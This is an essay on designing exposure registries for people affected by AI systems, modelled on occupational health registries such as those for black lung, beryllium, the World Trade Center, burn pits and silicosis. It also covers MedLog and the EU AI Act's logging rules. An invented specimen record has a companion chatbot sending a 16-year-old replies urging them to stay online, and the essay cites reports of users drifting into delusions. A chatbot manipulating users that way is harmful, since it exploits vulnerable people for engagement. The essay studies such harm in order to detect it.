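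A registry could therefore count a person as exposed to an AI deployment whenever an identified version of a system produces outputs for or about that person that could affect them. The dose would be the number and kind of those outputs and the period over which they were produced. No standards body has adopted this proposed definition. Combining these quantities into a single score now would be a mistake, because any weighting would be a guess. If a registry keeps the raw quantities, researchers can calculate a better dose once they know more.

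The four traditional methods all have counterparts for AI deployments. A personal usage log resembles a dosimeter. On a few days, an inspector could sample the targets a warehouse system sets, much as a hygienist samples air. If the logs are gone, a researcher could build a matrix from job titles, sites and the dates of software updates, and assign a typical exposure to every picker in a given warehouse in a given year. Researchers could also ask workers about their exposure, but only if the workers knew about the system.

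Existing proposals for AI safety at work focus more on the system than on recording which workers were exposed to it. Howard and Schulte list five options, including joint evaluations by developers and safety staff, independent audits and certification. *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) adds continuous monitoring and retraining after a system goes into use. An employer could do all of this well and still not know, ten years later, which employees had worked under which version of a system.

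### People who never see the system

Unlike miners, who can see and taste the dust, decision subjects may not know that a system has assessed them. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes software at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York that predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. The prediction appears on the screens of booking staff, who may call the patient or book someone else into the same slot. A patient who then waits an hour in a crowded clinic can't see that a prediction may have contributed to the wait.

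The software scored 791,319 patients in eight months. Miners can be asked about their past exposure as a last resort, but asking these patients whether an AI system had ever assessed them would reveal very little. Only a log can show who was exposed. It has to name the person the output is about as well as the person who used the system, because a log of users alone would list the booking staff and no patients.

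### MedLog

The New York records come from a trial of MedLog, a logging protocol for medical AI that Noori and colleagues designed. It follows the example of syslog, a standard that lets very different computers record events in a common format. Every time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields:

1. **Header:** the time, the server, the version of the protocol and an identifier for the event.
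2. **Model:** the model and its version, with references to its documentation.
3. **User:** the person or program that called the model.
4. **Target:** the patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output.
5. **Inputs:** the data or instructions the model received, or a pointer to where they are stored.
6. **Internal artifacts:** reasoning traces, documents the model looked up and estimates of its own uncertainty.
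7. **Outputs:** the scores, text or recommendations meant for patients or staff.
8. **Outcomes:** what the staff then did and what happened to the patient.
9. **Feedback:** users' ratings and comments.

When the model starts, the system sends a first message with the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages include the same event identifier and add the remaining fields as the information arrives. This way, there is a record even if the run fails, and a hospital can add an outcome long after the event. The hospital can find the outcome through an automated search of patient records, for example, or from a doctor's statement, and can note how strongly it is linked to the event. If a doctor orders a blood test 20 minutes after an alarm, the timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

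Fields 2, 4 and 7, with the time from the header, are almost exactly what an exposure registry needs. But the target field is optional for models whose outputs do not concern a particular person or thing, and hospitals with few resources can begin with only the header, model and outputs. That minimal version would help an engineer find faults but would not show which patients had been exposed.

Hospitals can also choose how much to log and how long to keep it, and can keep summaries longer than detailed records. Noori and colleagues suggest compact records for routine monitoring and detailed traces for selected cases, which a hospital might choose at random, because the risk is high, or because the model has just been updated. They warn that logging triggered by risk favours cases that already look unusual over routine ones, which might reveal harm that develops slowly.

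Random sampling avoids that bias but can leave exposed people out of a registry. A hospital that keeps one record in ten can still estimate its total use of the model by multiplying by ten. But if the model produced five outputs about a patient, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the hospital kept none of them, and the patient would look like someone who was never exposed. A registry therefore needs at least a brief entry for every output, even if the hospital keeps full details for only a sample.

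Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places:

| Deployment | Days | Patients | Records | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern: warnings of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 | about 1,056 |
| Ho Chi Minh City: warnings of worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 | about 227 |
| San Diego: answers for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 | about 63 |
| New York: predictions of missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | about 3.7 |

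A patient in Bern had nearly 300 times as many records as one in New York, but not necessarily 300 times the exposure. The Bern system recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, so 1,056 records cover about 88 hours in intensive care, most of them without an alarm. The New York analysis used only the last prediction before each appointment. In San Diego, a language model answered the same questions repeatedly so that the software could take a majority vote, and the answers went into a report on the quality of care. In Ho Chi Minh City, the system created a record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%, so its log has no entries for the hours when the probability was lower.

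The number of records is therefore a poor measure of dose. A better measure would be the number of alarms that reached a doctor for Bern, and the number of appointments at which staff acted on the score for New York. The New York figure would be hard to obtain because departments respond to the scores in different ways.

### What the Bern alarms revealed

Staff in Bern had complained that the system kept raising alarms just after patients arrived. The logs confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients whose organs later failed as for those who stayed stable, so the early alarms were of little use to doctors. The hospital sensibly stopped sending them. This changed the exposure but not the model, so a log that recorded the model version but not the alarm policy would have missed it.

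The logs also revealed a fault that staff at the bedside could not see. When the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, the average predicted risk for patients who were about to deteriorate was 0.18. When the test was more than 22 hours old, it was 0.01. The model apparently treated the lack of a recent test as a sign that doctors were not worried, so a low score could simply mean that the data were old. The developers had anticipated this effect, but earlier testing had found it minor, partly because that testing left out periods with missing measurements.

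Doctors may have been reacting to the model too. In the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, the chance of a new blood test was 74%, compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the alarm, since a doctor may have noticed the same decline independently. The model also predicted circulatory failure somewhat less accurately for women than for men.

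These findings make a good case for logging, but they concern software behaviour over about three months. The clinical trial around the Bern pilot measures deaths within 28 days. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that many outcomes appear years later, in records held by other institutions. MedLog would also miss a patient who asks a consumer chatbot for advice on a personal phone, the kind of use described in Case B.

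### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 12 leaves the content of the log largely open, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. It also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, which would partly solve the problem of people not knowing they are exposed.

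None of these three duties applies yet. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, they start on 2 December 2027, under a postponement that became law in July and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

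The high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before their starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The employer in Case A could therefore install its software in 2026 and, without significantly changing its design, never come under the logging rules. Those rules would probably not cover Case B either, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses.

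The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also very short for harm that develops slowly. If a warehouse worker develops a shoulder injury after two years and the employer has kept only the minimum, three quarters of the exposure record is gone. For a disease with a latency of 25 years, the remaining logs would cover only 2% of that period. US employers must keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for at least 30 years. The Act's logs are mainly for tracing faults and monitoring how a system operates, and six months may be enough for that. Keeping every log for decades would be a poor remedy, since the logs contain far more personal detail than a study of shoulder injuries needs. An employer could instead extract a short summary for each person before deleting the log.

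### Registers of systems

The AI Act also creates a public register. Article 49 requires providers to enter most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, and Article 71 requires the European Commission to run it. The duty to register has little practical effect before December 2027 because the rules on which systems count as high-risk have been postponed, although these two Articles have not.

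An entry will name the provider and describe the system's purpose, the data it uses, how it works and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system, but private employers need not. In Case A, the database would show that the scheduling software exists, but not that this employer applies it to 20,000 people.

The EU database has other gaps. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, under *Article 49, EU AI Act*. Safety systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though it falls within a listed area, must still register but now has to supply less information, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The July amendments removed the summary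 of the provider's reasons and the list of countries, both of which would have helped anyone trying to find the people affected.

Registers elsewhere are older but incomplete. Amsterdam's describes what each listed system is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it. The British government requires its departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the official website in January 2025. The US government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI but left out the Department of Defense. All three cover only the public sector, so neither invented case would appear in them.

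*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most advanced models. Developers would report details such as a model's size, training data, test results and functions, and check the entry twice a year. Such a register could help a researcher find out what version 4.2 of a system was, but the researcher would still need the deployer's records to learn who had been exposed to it.

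### Two specimen records

An exposure registry could summarise each person's logs once a week. The table shows one such record for each case, with all details invented.

| Field | Case A: warehouse worker | Case B: chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Worker 04417, a picker | Volunteer 2093, aged 16 |
| Role | Decision subject | User |
| Week | 2–8 November 2026 | 2–8 November 2026 |
| System | Pace-setting software, version 4.2 | Chatbot, version 7.1 until Wednesday, then 7.2 |
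| Time | 38 hours in five shifts | 11 hours on seven days, 4 of them after 11 p.m. |
| Outputs received | 190 targets, on average 115 items an hour, at most 140 | 640 replies |
| Type of output | Two shift changes at less than a day's notice, one warning for slow work | 410 replies about school and games, 218 about loneliness, 12 urging the user to stay online |
| Physical load | 4,370 items lifted, about 17.5 tonnes | Not recorded |
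| Changes by staff | Supervisor lowered the target twice | None |
| Other exposure | Unknown | About 3 hours with another chatbot, by the user's own estimate |
| Sources | Payroll, usage log, stock records | Usage log, questionnaire |
| Outcome | Blank until an examination | Blank until an examination |

The record for Case A includes the physical load because the software can injure a shoulder only through the lifting. If workers with the same load but more erratic targets slept worse, that would suggest the psychosocial part of the dose was responsible. The record for Case B leaves out the conversations. A program would have to sort the replies into types before the firm deleted the text, and people would need to check a sample of its decisions then, because later researchers could not correct them once the text was gone.

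Storage would not be an obstacle, since one record a week for 20,000 workers comes to just over a million a year, and the New York hospitals produced almost three million in eight months. Accuracy is a bigger worry. If a picker works under a colleague's login, the registry will record the 17.5 tonnes the picker lifted as the colleague's. Shared chatbot accounts would cause the same kind of error in Case B.

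## Enrolling the exposed people and obtaining consent

In the two specimen records, Worker 04417 and Volunteer 2093 are already in a registry. There are four main ways to enrol people. An employer can hand over its staff roster. A law can make participation compulsory. An authority can enrol everyone who meets certain criteria and let them leave if they object. Or the organisers can invite volunteers. Australia's compulsory notification of silicosis is a different kind of duty, because it falls on doctors and starts with a diagnosis.

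A mine can give a worker's name to an exposure registry without asking him, but a clinic can't X-ray him unless he comes in.

### Compulsory X-rays without a list of miners

A legal duty to examine workers does not ensure that all of them are examined. In *Submission of mandatory respiratory health examinations among US coal miners*, Hall, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) checked how often new miners had the two chest X-rays that US law requires. Of the 115,093 miners who entered the industry between June 1971 and March 2019 and took part in the federal surveillance programme at some point, only 43.9% had the first X-ray as new miners, and 13.4% had both.

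Of the miners who had the first X-ray, 30.6% returned for the compulsory second one. Participation in the programme's voluntary examinations has been between 30% and 45% over the past 20 years, so the compulsory X-ray did no better than the voluntary ones. Some of the miners who didn't return had left the industry and were no longer required to have the second X-ray. Others had moved house and missed the reminder, changed mines, never heard of the requirement or feared for their jobs.

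The figures look better after 2014, when new rules extended the duty to surface miners and contractors. Among 12,554 miners who started after the change, 80% had the first X-ray, but only 9.3% had both. Part of the improvement comes from the new groups, since 85.8% of contractors had the first X-ray, compared with 70.7% of underground miners. The method also makes recent years look better, because miners who skip the first X-ray are counted as missing it only if they come for a later one, and recent starters have had less time to do so. For example, a miner who started in 2017, skipped the first X-ray and has not come since does not appear in the data.

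Nobody can correct for this, because no list of new miners exists. Mine operators tell MSHA every quarter how many people they employ, but not which of them are new to the industry. NIOSH learns of new miners only when their first X-ray arrives, so it cannot remind those who have skipped it. Enforcement has been rare. Hall and colleagues learned of only 18 citations against mine operators for missing examinations, and an internal review found no case that NIOSH had referred to MSHA.

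Compulsory testing also requires clinics that workers can reach. The breathing test became compulsory for new miners at the end of 2018, but in the first few months only 125 of the 731 new miners who had an X-ray also took the test. In June 2022, a third of active mines still had no clinic approved for the test within 50 miles. The law does not require anyone to pay for miners' travel or time away from work.

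The employer in Case A, the invented warehouse system, could avoid the worst of these failures cheaply. The software could add workers to the registry on the day it first sets them a target, and the registry could then send each of them an appointment. Agency staff brought in before Christmas would be in the usage log but perhaps not on the payroll, so someone should compare the two lists regularly. Ideally, workers would have their first examination before their first shift. Hall and colleagues explain that a fit young miner can lose a good deal of lung function before a test looks abnormal compared with the general population, and that only an earlier test of the same person reveals the loss. A strong warehouse picker could presumably lose shoulder function unnoticed in the same way.

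### Starting 18 years late

A plant in eastern Pennsylvania processed beryllium, a light metal that can cause a chronic lung disease, from 1957 until 1978. Screening of its former workers began in autumn 1996. Rosenman, Hertzberg and colleagues (2005) describe the search for them in *Chronic Beryllium Disease and Sensitization at a Beryllium Processing Facility*. The researchers took names from personnel records and addresses from tax filings. They telephoned, knocked on doors and asked long-serving workers to help find old colleagues.

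Their list had 1,351 names. Of these people, 24.4% had died before the screening began, and the researchers could not find another 10.8%. They located the remaining 875, but 160 of those had never worked at the plant. Some had worked for the same company elsewhere, and others had applied for a job and passed the medical but never started. A roster can therefore include unexposed people as well as omit exposed ones, and each unexposed person on it makes the hazard look milder.

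Of the remaining 715, about 91% filled in the questionnaire and 74% had at least the blood test and the chest X-ray, which is good participation for people contacted so late. Among the 577 people tested for a reaction to beryllium, 44 had definite or probable beryllium disease. Another 40 were sensitised, meaning their immune systems reacted to the metal but they had no diagnosed disease. If the disease had already killed some of their colleagues, these numbers understate the damage, but no examination can now show whether it had.

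People who declined screening gave sensible reasons. Some felt too old for the result to matter or knew of no effective treatment, and some worried about losing their health insurance when no compensation was yet available. Others assumed that the screening did not concern them because they had worked at the plant only briefly. They may have been wrong, since the sensitised workers had spent 2.7 years there on average, compared with 8.7 years for those with no sign of harm.

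Warehouse workers who stay three months could easily make the same mistake. In Case A, the registry should ask them for a personal phone number or email address before they leave, because their work accounts stop working on their last day. It should also check the payroll against the log so that it doesn't count a clerk who never received a target as an exposed picker.

### The World Trade Center registry

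A plant has personnel files, but nobody had a list of everyone who was in lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001. The World Trade Center Health Registry opened to four groups: rescue and recovery workers, residents, pupils and school staff, and people who were in nearby buildings or passing by. *Measuring and maximizing coverage in the World Trade Center Health Registry* (Murphy, Brackbill and colleagues, 2007) estimated that 409,492 people were eligible. About 17% enrolled, through interviews in 2003 and 2004.

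| Group | Estimated eligible | Interviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue and recovery workers | 91,469 | 30,665 | 33.5% |
| Residents | 57,511 | 14,665 | 25.5% |
| Pupils and school staff | 15,197 | 2,646 | 17.4% |
| Building occupants and passersby | 362,092 | 43,487 | 12.0% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the columns add up to more than the number of individuals. The estimates also vary in quality. A census in 2000 had counted the residents, but only 239 of the 1,212 businesses in the most badly damaged buildings reported their staff numbers, so the organisers estimated the rest from company size and office space. They put the number of people in the twin towers that morning at 24,015, while an average based on the turnstiles gave 14,154.

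The organisers asked employers, government agencies and unions for lists of names, and ran a publicity campaign with a telephone line and a website. The lists produced more than 130,000 of the 197,000 potential registrants, and the rest came forward themselves. But according to *Association Between Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Mortality Among Responders and Civilians*, only 30% of those who enrolled came from the lists. Roughly one in six listed people enrolled, compared with three in four of those who came forward.

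Late and duplicate records created a lot of work for the registry. A list of about 95,000 people with security badges for the Trade Center buildings arrived nine months into a planned twelve months of interviewing. By then the organisers had the resources to follow up only 30% of the names by both letter and telephone. They also found more than 20,000 duplicate entries, even though they had names, addresses and some social security numbers to match.

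Self-selection seems to have biased the results only moderately. An early check reported by Murphy and colleagues suggested that illness might be slightly overstated, as one would expect if people with symptoms were keener to join. Later dropout had the opposite effect. *Evaluation of non-response bias in a cohort study* (Yu, Brackbill and colleagues, 2015) compared people who answered all three surveys up to 2012 with people who missed one. In the second survey, 24.7% of those who later dropped out rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 19.4% of those who stayed. People recruited from lists were also more likely to drop out than volunteers.

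The links between exposure and illness did not differ significantly between registrants who stayed and those who missed a survey. This is encouraging for comparisons between heavily and lightly exposed registrants. The finding does not cover the 83% who never enrolled, because Yu and colleagues had no answers from them.

### The burn pit registry

US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan burned much of their rubbish in open pits, and many veterans blamed the smoke for later illness. In 2013 Congress ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to set up a registry, which opened nationally in June 2014. Joining was voluntary. A veteran needed a secure Defense Department account and had to accept a consent form and submit an online questionnaire of about 140 questions. By February 2022, about 21,000 people had logged in without consenting, and about 131,000 had started the questionnaire but never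 submitted it.

The National Academies' *Reassessment of the Department of Veterans Affairs Airborne Hazards* (2022) put participation at 3.9% of those eligible from the 1990–1991 Gulf War era and 11.0% of those eligible from the period after the 2001 attacks. In the later group, women, Black veterans and people over 50 were under-represented. Only 2.2% of all participants reported none of the 21 health conditions on the form. This low figure partly reflects the inclusion of allergies, insomnia and frequent snoring, but it also suggests that few people who felt perfectly well joined.

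Recruitment may also have discouraged healthier veterans. In interviews and focus groups commissioned by VA, some veterans thought the registry was meant for people with worse exposures or worse health. Others feared that taking part would use up resources that someone else needed more. Veterans with mild symptoms might therefore have stayed away, which would make the registry's participants sicker on average than exposed veterans as a whole.

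The exposure data were no better. About 91% of participants had been near a burn pit on at least one deployment, so there were few unexposed people to compare them with. An earlier committee had found that participants who reported more asbestos exposure also reported more neurological, immune and liver conditions, which does not fit the known effects of asbestos. Participants could not update their health information after submitting the form, so the registry could not track changes in their health.

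More volunteers would not have solved the problem because, as the National Academies explained, a large unrepresentative sample gives a precise but wrong estimate. They called the registry's research and surveillance aims "unattainable" and recommended ending the registry in its existing form while keeping a much simpler roster of concerned veterans, mainly for communication and health care.

Since August 2024, VA has instead enrolled everyone whose Defense Department records show service in an eligible place and period, unless the person opts out through an online form. This brought the total to more than 4.7 million people, living and dead (VA, 2024). The registry holds deployment locations, military personnel information and demographic details, but no medical information. Joining or leaving does not affect anyone's health care or benefits.

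Two years earlier the National Academies had seen no discernible benefit in automatic enrolment. They were considering a registry built around a long questionnaire, which people enrolled by default would probably have left unfinished. The main product of the redesigned registry is the list of names. It provides a denominator that the volunteers could not, and including the dead avoids the gap that Rosenman and colleagues found at the beryllium plant. Researchers still have to link the names to health records to learn about illness, and having been in Kuwait in 2004 is a very crude measure of how much smoke a person breathed.

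### How volunteers distort a rate

In Case B, the hypothetical companion chatbot, the firm would have to recruit people much as the old burn pit registry did. Suppose the chatbot has harmed 1% of its 5 million users. The firm invites all users to join a registry, and 3% of the harmed users enrol, compared with 1% of the others.

| | All users | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 50,000 | 1,500 |
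| Not harmed | 4,950,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 51,000 |
| Share harmed | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The registry nearly triples the true rate without a single false answer. In general, if p is the share of users harmed, a the share of harmed users who enrol and b the share of other users who enrol, then

share harmed in the registry = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If a publicity campaign raised enrolment tenfold, to 30% and 10%, the registry would have 510,000 members and a narrower margin of error, but its harm rate would still be 2.9%. The registry can also understate harm. If harmed users are ashamed or have closed their accounts, and only 0.5% of them enrol, the registry's harm rate is 0.5%, half the chatbot's true rate. The firm would not know which had happened, because it would not know a.

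Comparisons within the registry can also be misleading. Suppose heavy and light users are equally likely to come to harm, at 1% each. After news reports about people who spent whole nights with the chatbot, 6% of harmed heavy users enrol, compared with 2% of harmed light users and 1% of unharmed users in both groups. The registry then shows harm in 5.7% of heavy users and 2.0% of light users, so heavy use looks almost three times as dangerous even though it made no difference. Yu and colleagues found no serious distortion of this kind among people who dropped out of the Trade Center surveys, but a registry that recruits through alarming headlines could not assume it would avoid the problem.

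Inviting people when they open an account would help more than publicity, because harm from the chatbot cannot yet influence who accepts. Lonely or anxious people may still be more willing to join, but a questionnaire at the start would record how they felt before they used the product. The firm could also pick new users at random and focus on persuading them to join, with several reminders and perhaps a small payment. A random sample of 10,000 in which most people agree is better for estimating a rate than half a million volunteers.

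The firm has an advantage over VA and the New York organisers because its logs cover users who decline as well as users who join. It could compare the two groups' hours, late-night sessions and types of conversation, using totals that identify nobody. If the volunteers used the chatbot twice as much as everyone else, researchers could adjust for that, but not for differences in distress that the logs don't show.

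### Enrolment without consent

Default enrolment largely avoids this bias. Suppose an authority could enrol all 5 million users, and 10% of harmed users and 5% of the others opted out. The harm rate on the list would be 0.95% instead of 1%, a negligible error. However, most people on the list would not have explicitly agreed to be on it.

Public health officials have long accepted collecting data without consent for some purposes. Under the World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, individuals have an obligation to contribute when a system needs reliable and complete data and has suitable protections in place. Informed consent is not ethically necessary in those circumstances. The reasoning is that everyone benefits from knowing where a hazard is, and gaps in the data can hide harm in the groups that most need help. If the worst-affected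 workers are the least likely to sign a consent form, requiring signatures keeps them out of the registry while they remain exposed to the hazard.

Under the guidelines' conditions, those in charge must identify the risks to people beforehand, reduce them and disclose them. They should not share identifiable data with agencies that are likely to use it against those people. An obligation to contribute makes little sense if nobody acts on the results. The argument is addressed to governments and public health bodies, which are supposed to answer to the public, so a company that profits from a chatbot cannot simply use it to justify monitoring 5 million customers.

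Whether to list people without consent also depends on what the registry records. It seems reasonable when the entry is a name, a date and a software version, and much less so when someone has to classify their private conversations first. VA's registry records where people served, which the Defense Department already knew, whereas a registry for Case B would record that a 16-year-old had received 218 replies about loneliness in one week.

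A right to leave a registry protects people only if they know they are enrolled. Veterans who are unsure can ask a local environmental health coordinator, according to My Air Force Benefits' *VA redesigns and expands Burn Pit Registry*, but they have to suspect they are enrolled before they would ask, so a letter to each person would be better. The registry can also keep an anonymous count of those who leave, by age group and level of exposure, so that it can still include them in the denominator when it calculates rates.

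### Pressure on workers

A worker's consent or refusal can also be a poor guide to what they want, because both can result from pressure to keep the job. If the employer in Case A gives every new picker a registry form with the contract, someone on probation will probably sign whatever the manager hands over. A year later, the same person may refuse an examination because a bad shoulder could cost them the job.

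For that reason, the employer should not rely on signatures to justify the list. A law or an agreement with the workers' representatives could require that every worker under the system be listed and given a plain notice of what the entry contains. The examination can remain voluntary, as it is under the silica rules, which require the employer to offer an examination but let the worker decline it. An outside clinic should send the invitations, and the employer should never learn who declined.

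Some health data would be missing under this arrangement, and the coal programme shows how much that could be. But the registry would still show who had not been examined. If 40% of pickers at one site skipped the examination and 10% skipped it at another, someone could find out why.

### Members of the public

Enrolling the public raises several problems that barely arise in a warehouse. The first is identifying the person behind each account. The New York organisers had to remove 20,000 duplicates even though their database contained names and addresses. In Case B, the accounts are under invented names, and linking them to real people would create a new danger, because anyone who obtained the link could read a named person's confessions. Volunteers could instead give their contact details to a separate body, which would hold the key linking account numbers to names. The other users would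 stay anonymous.

Minors cannot consent in the same way as adults. Parents enrolled children in the Trade Center registry (WTC Health Registry, 2026), and *The Association between Socioeconomic Status and Race/Ethnicity with Home Evacuation* reports 3,094 proxy enrolments in total. Those parents knew that their children had been near the towers. But a parent may not know that a daughter talks to a chatbot every night, and she may be doing so because of trouble at home. If the registry requires a parent's permission, it will lose some of the teenagers it most needs to hear from, but if it doesn't, a company will be collecting intimate information from children without their parents' knowledge.

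An independent ethics committee might let older teenagers answer a short anonymous survey on their own but require a parent's agreement for long-term follow-up. The registry should ask those it follows for consent again when they turn 18, since a decision their parent made when they were 13 should not bind them as adults. These safeguards fail if a 13-year-old has entered a false date of birth, and stricter age checks would mean collecting identity documents from everyone.

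Many users also talk to more than one product. Volunteer 2093 spent about three hours a week with another chatbot. Permission to use one firm's logs does not cover the other's, and two registries would count the same teenager twice while each recorded only part of their exposure. Canada's dose registry solves this problem for radiation workers with several employers. A shared registry for chatbots would need similar cooperation between competitors, or volunteers willing to download their records from each service and share them.

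Some people are affected by an AI system without having agreed to use it. The New York patients did not know about the model that predicted missed appointments, so they could not have volunteered for a registry. The passersby near the Trade Center knew what had happened to them, yet only 11% of the large group of passersby and occupants of less damaged buildings enrolled. The organisation that runs the system therefore has to compile the list of decision subjects from its logs and tell them that they are on it. Other people leave no usable record. When a user of the chatbot in Case B complains to it about his wife, the replies may change how he treats her, but she has no account to enrol and the log may contain nothing about her except her first name.

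## Following people up and finding harm

The redesigned burn pit registry lists more than 4.7 million people but contains no medical information. To learn about their health, someone has to examine them, question them or look them up in other records, and has to do so more than once to detect diseases that develop slowly.

### Planning the follow-up

Follow-up starts with a baseline, a record of each person's health before the exposure has had time to affect it. In 2016 a radiologist in eastern Kentucky told NIOSH that he was seeing far more severe black lung than before. In *Resurgence of Progressive Massive Fibrosis in Coal Miners*, Blackley, Crum and colleagues counted 60 cases at his practice in under two years. They had no earlier X-rays of these men, so they could not tell when the disease had begun or which mining practices had caused it. A baseline also lets doctors measure change.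 *A systematic review and meta-analysis on international studies of prevalence* defines black lung as rapidly progressive if, within five years, a miner develops a large scar or the small spots become denser by more than one step on a 12-point version of the ILO scale.

How often to check people depends on how fast the harm develops and how long it lasts. An X-ray every five years will eventually find lung scars because they are permanent, but a mental crisis can pass before the next check. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that many clinicians see a minority of chatbot users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Suppose such a crisis begins at a random time and lasts three weeks. The chance that a yearly questionnaire arrives during the crisis is 3/52, or about 6%. With a questionnaire every four weeks, the chance is 75%.

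The organisers also need a case definition, a rule for deciding who counts as harmed. The coal programme counts an X-ray graded 1/0 or higher as black lung. Perret and colleagues warn that screening only for the typical nodules can miss other diseases that coal dust causes, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A definition can also be too loose. If the employer in Case A, the invented warehouse system, counted every sore shoulder after a double shift, nearly everyone would be a case. The organisers should set the definition before they see any results, or they could choose the one that gives the answer they want.

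Examinations and questionnaires reach only the people who take part, so registries also use hospital records, compensation claims and death certificates, which have their own gaps. An American death certificate lists only the job a person held for most of their working life. Mazurek and colleagues found that 493 of 1,748 people whose certificates mentioned black lung had usually worked outside mining. Some had probably left the mines for construction or another trade. Death certificates also come long after exposure, so Mazurek and colleagues did not expect the stricter dust rules of 2014 to have much effect on deaths in 2020–2023.

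Follow-up has to continue after people leave. Black lung can worsen after a miner's last shift, and can appear in miners whose X-rays were clear when they left the industry. Examining only current staff can also understate how common a harm is. Suppose 1,000 warehouse pickers start work and 200 of them develop lasting shoulder trouble within two years. Of those 200, 150 quit, and so do 350 of the other 800. Among the 500 still at work, 50 have shoulder trouble, so a survey of current staff would give a rate of 10%, half the true rate of 20%.

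### Silicosis in the stone shops

Doctors in California had probably been seeing silicosis in countertop workers for some time before anyone counted the cases. These workers cut and polish engineered stone, which is sold as "quartz" and is usually more than 90% silica. Heinzerling, Flattery and colleagues (2026) report in *Silicosis among Workers Fabricating Engineered Stone (“Quartz”) Countertops* that the state's public health department learned of its first case in January 2019. The man had been diagnosed at 32 and died at 38.

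The department investigated his workplace and found two more cases among former employees, one of whom had already died. Screening of the 43 current employees found another five. One diagnosis had led to seven more, without a doctor having to report any of them.

For the rest of the state, the department relied mostly on hospital discharge data, electronic case reports and reports from doctors. By June 2026 it had identified 592 cases. Of these workers, 65 had received lung transplants and 31 had died. Half of the workers whose age was recorded were 46 or younger at diagnosis.

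Heinzerling and colleagues consider 592 an underestimate because the system depends largely on passive reporting, which requires a doctor to recognise the disease. Common early misdiagnoses include tuberculosis, pneumonia and sarcoidosis. California has tightened its silica rules in response to the findings and since June 2025 has required doctors to report each case within seven days, but cases they misdiagnose still go unreported.

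Queensland offered screening to all current and former fabricators, and more than 25% were diagnosed with silicosis. The Californian screening found five cases among 43 employees, or 12%, but it covered people who were still fit enough to work. California has thousands of current and former fabricators. If there were 5,000, and they were as badly affected as those in Queensland, the state would have at least 1,250 cases, more than twice the number it has found.

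### A national register of diagnoses

Australia opened its National Occupational Respiratory Disease Registry on 22 May 2024. Specialists in respiratory or occupational medicine must report every new case of silicosis within 30 days, whether or not the patient agrees. They must also upload a CT scan and describe the patient's job, workplace and exposure. They may report other work-related lung diseases, older cases of silicosis, and extra details such as lifestyle only if the patient consents.

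The registry received 121 notifications in its first 13 months, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Occupational Respiratory Disease Registry Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). Of these, 97 were for silicosis and nine for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

The data were incomplete despite the legal duty to notify cases. The Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Occupational Respiratory Disease Registry 12-month review* (2025) reports that only 158 of about 1,200 doctors in the two specialties had signed up to the online portal by the end of July 2025. Many of the others may never see a patient with dust disease, but some may not know about the duty. Early consultations suggested that some states were under-reporting silicosis. Fewer than half of patients agreed to provide the extra details, and only 30% of notifications included lung function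 tests.

Such a register is easy to misread. Doctors named Queensland as the main place of exposure in five silicosis cases, compared with 54 for New South Wales. This gap is a poor measure of the relative risk to stonemasons in the two states, because Queensland had already found many of its cases through screening, and doctors do not have to report a diagnosis made before the registry opened. Under-reporting could also explain part of the gap. Nobody can separate these explanations using the notifications alone.

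### Severe black lung outside the programme

Even an active programme misses people if it invites the wrong ones. In February 2017 the director of three black lung clinics in south-west Virginia asked NIOSH to help count the patients with the severe form of the disease. *Progressive Massive Fibrosis in Coal Miners From 3 Clinics in Virginia* (Blackley, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) reports 416 such patients among about 11,200 miners the clinics had seen since January 2013. That is 3.7%, but the rate among all miners could be much lower, because miners often go to such clinics when they are already ill or want compensation.

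Blackley, Reynolds and colleagues did not report how many of the 416 had ever taken part in the federal surveillance programme, so we don't know how many it missed. Among those whose employment status was known, 87.6% had retired. The programme offers X-rays to working miners, so it could not have detected disease that developed after they retired. But 42 of the men were still working in mines when the clinics X-rayed them, and they would have been entitled to the programme's examinations.

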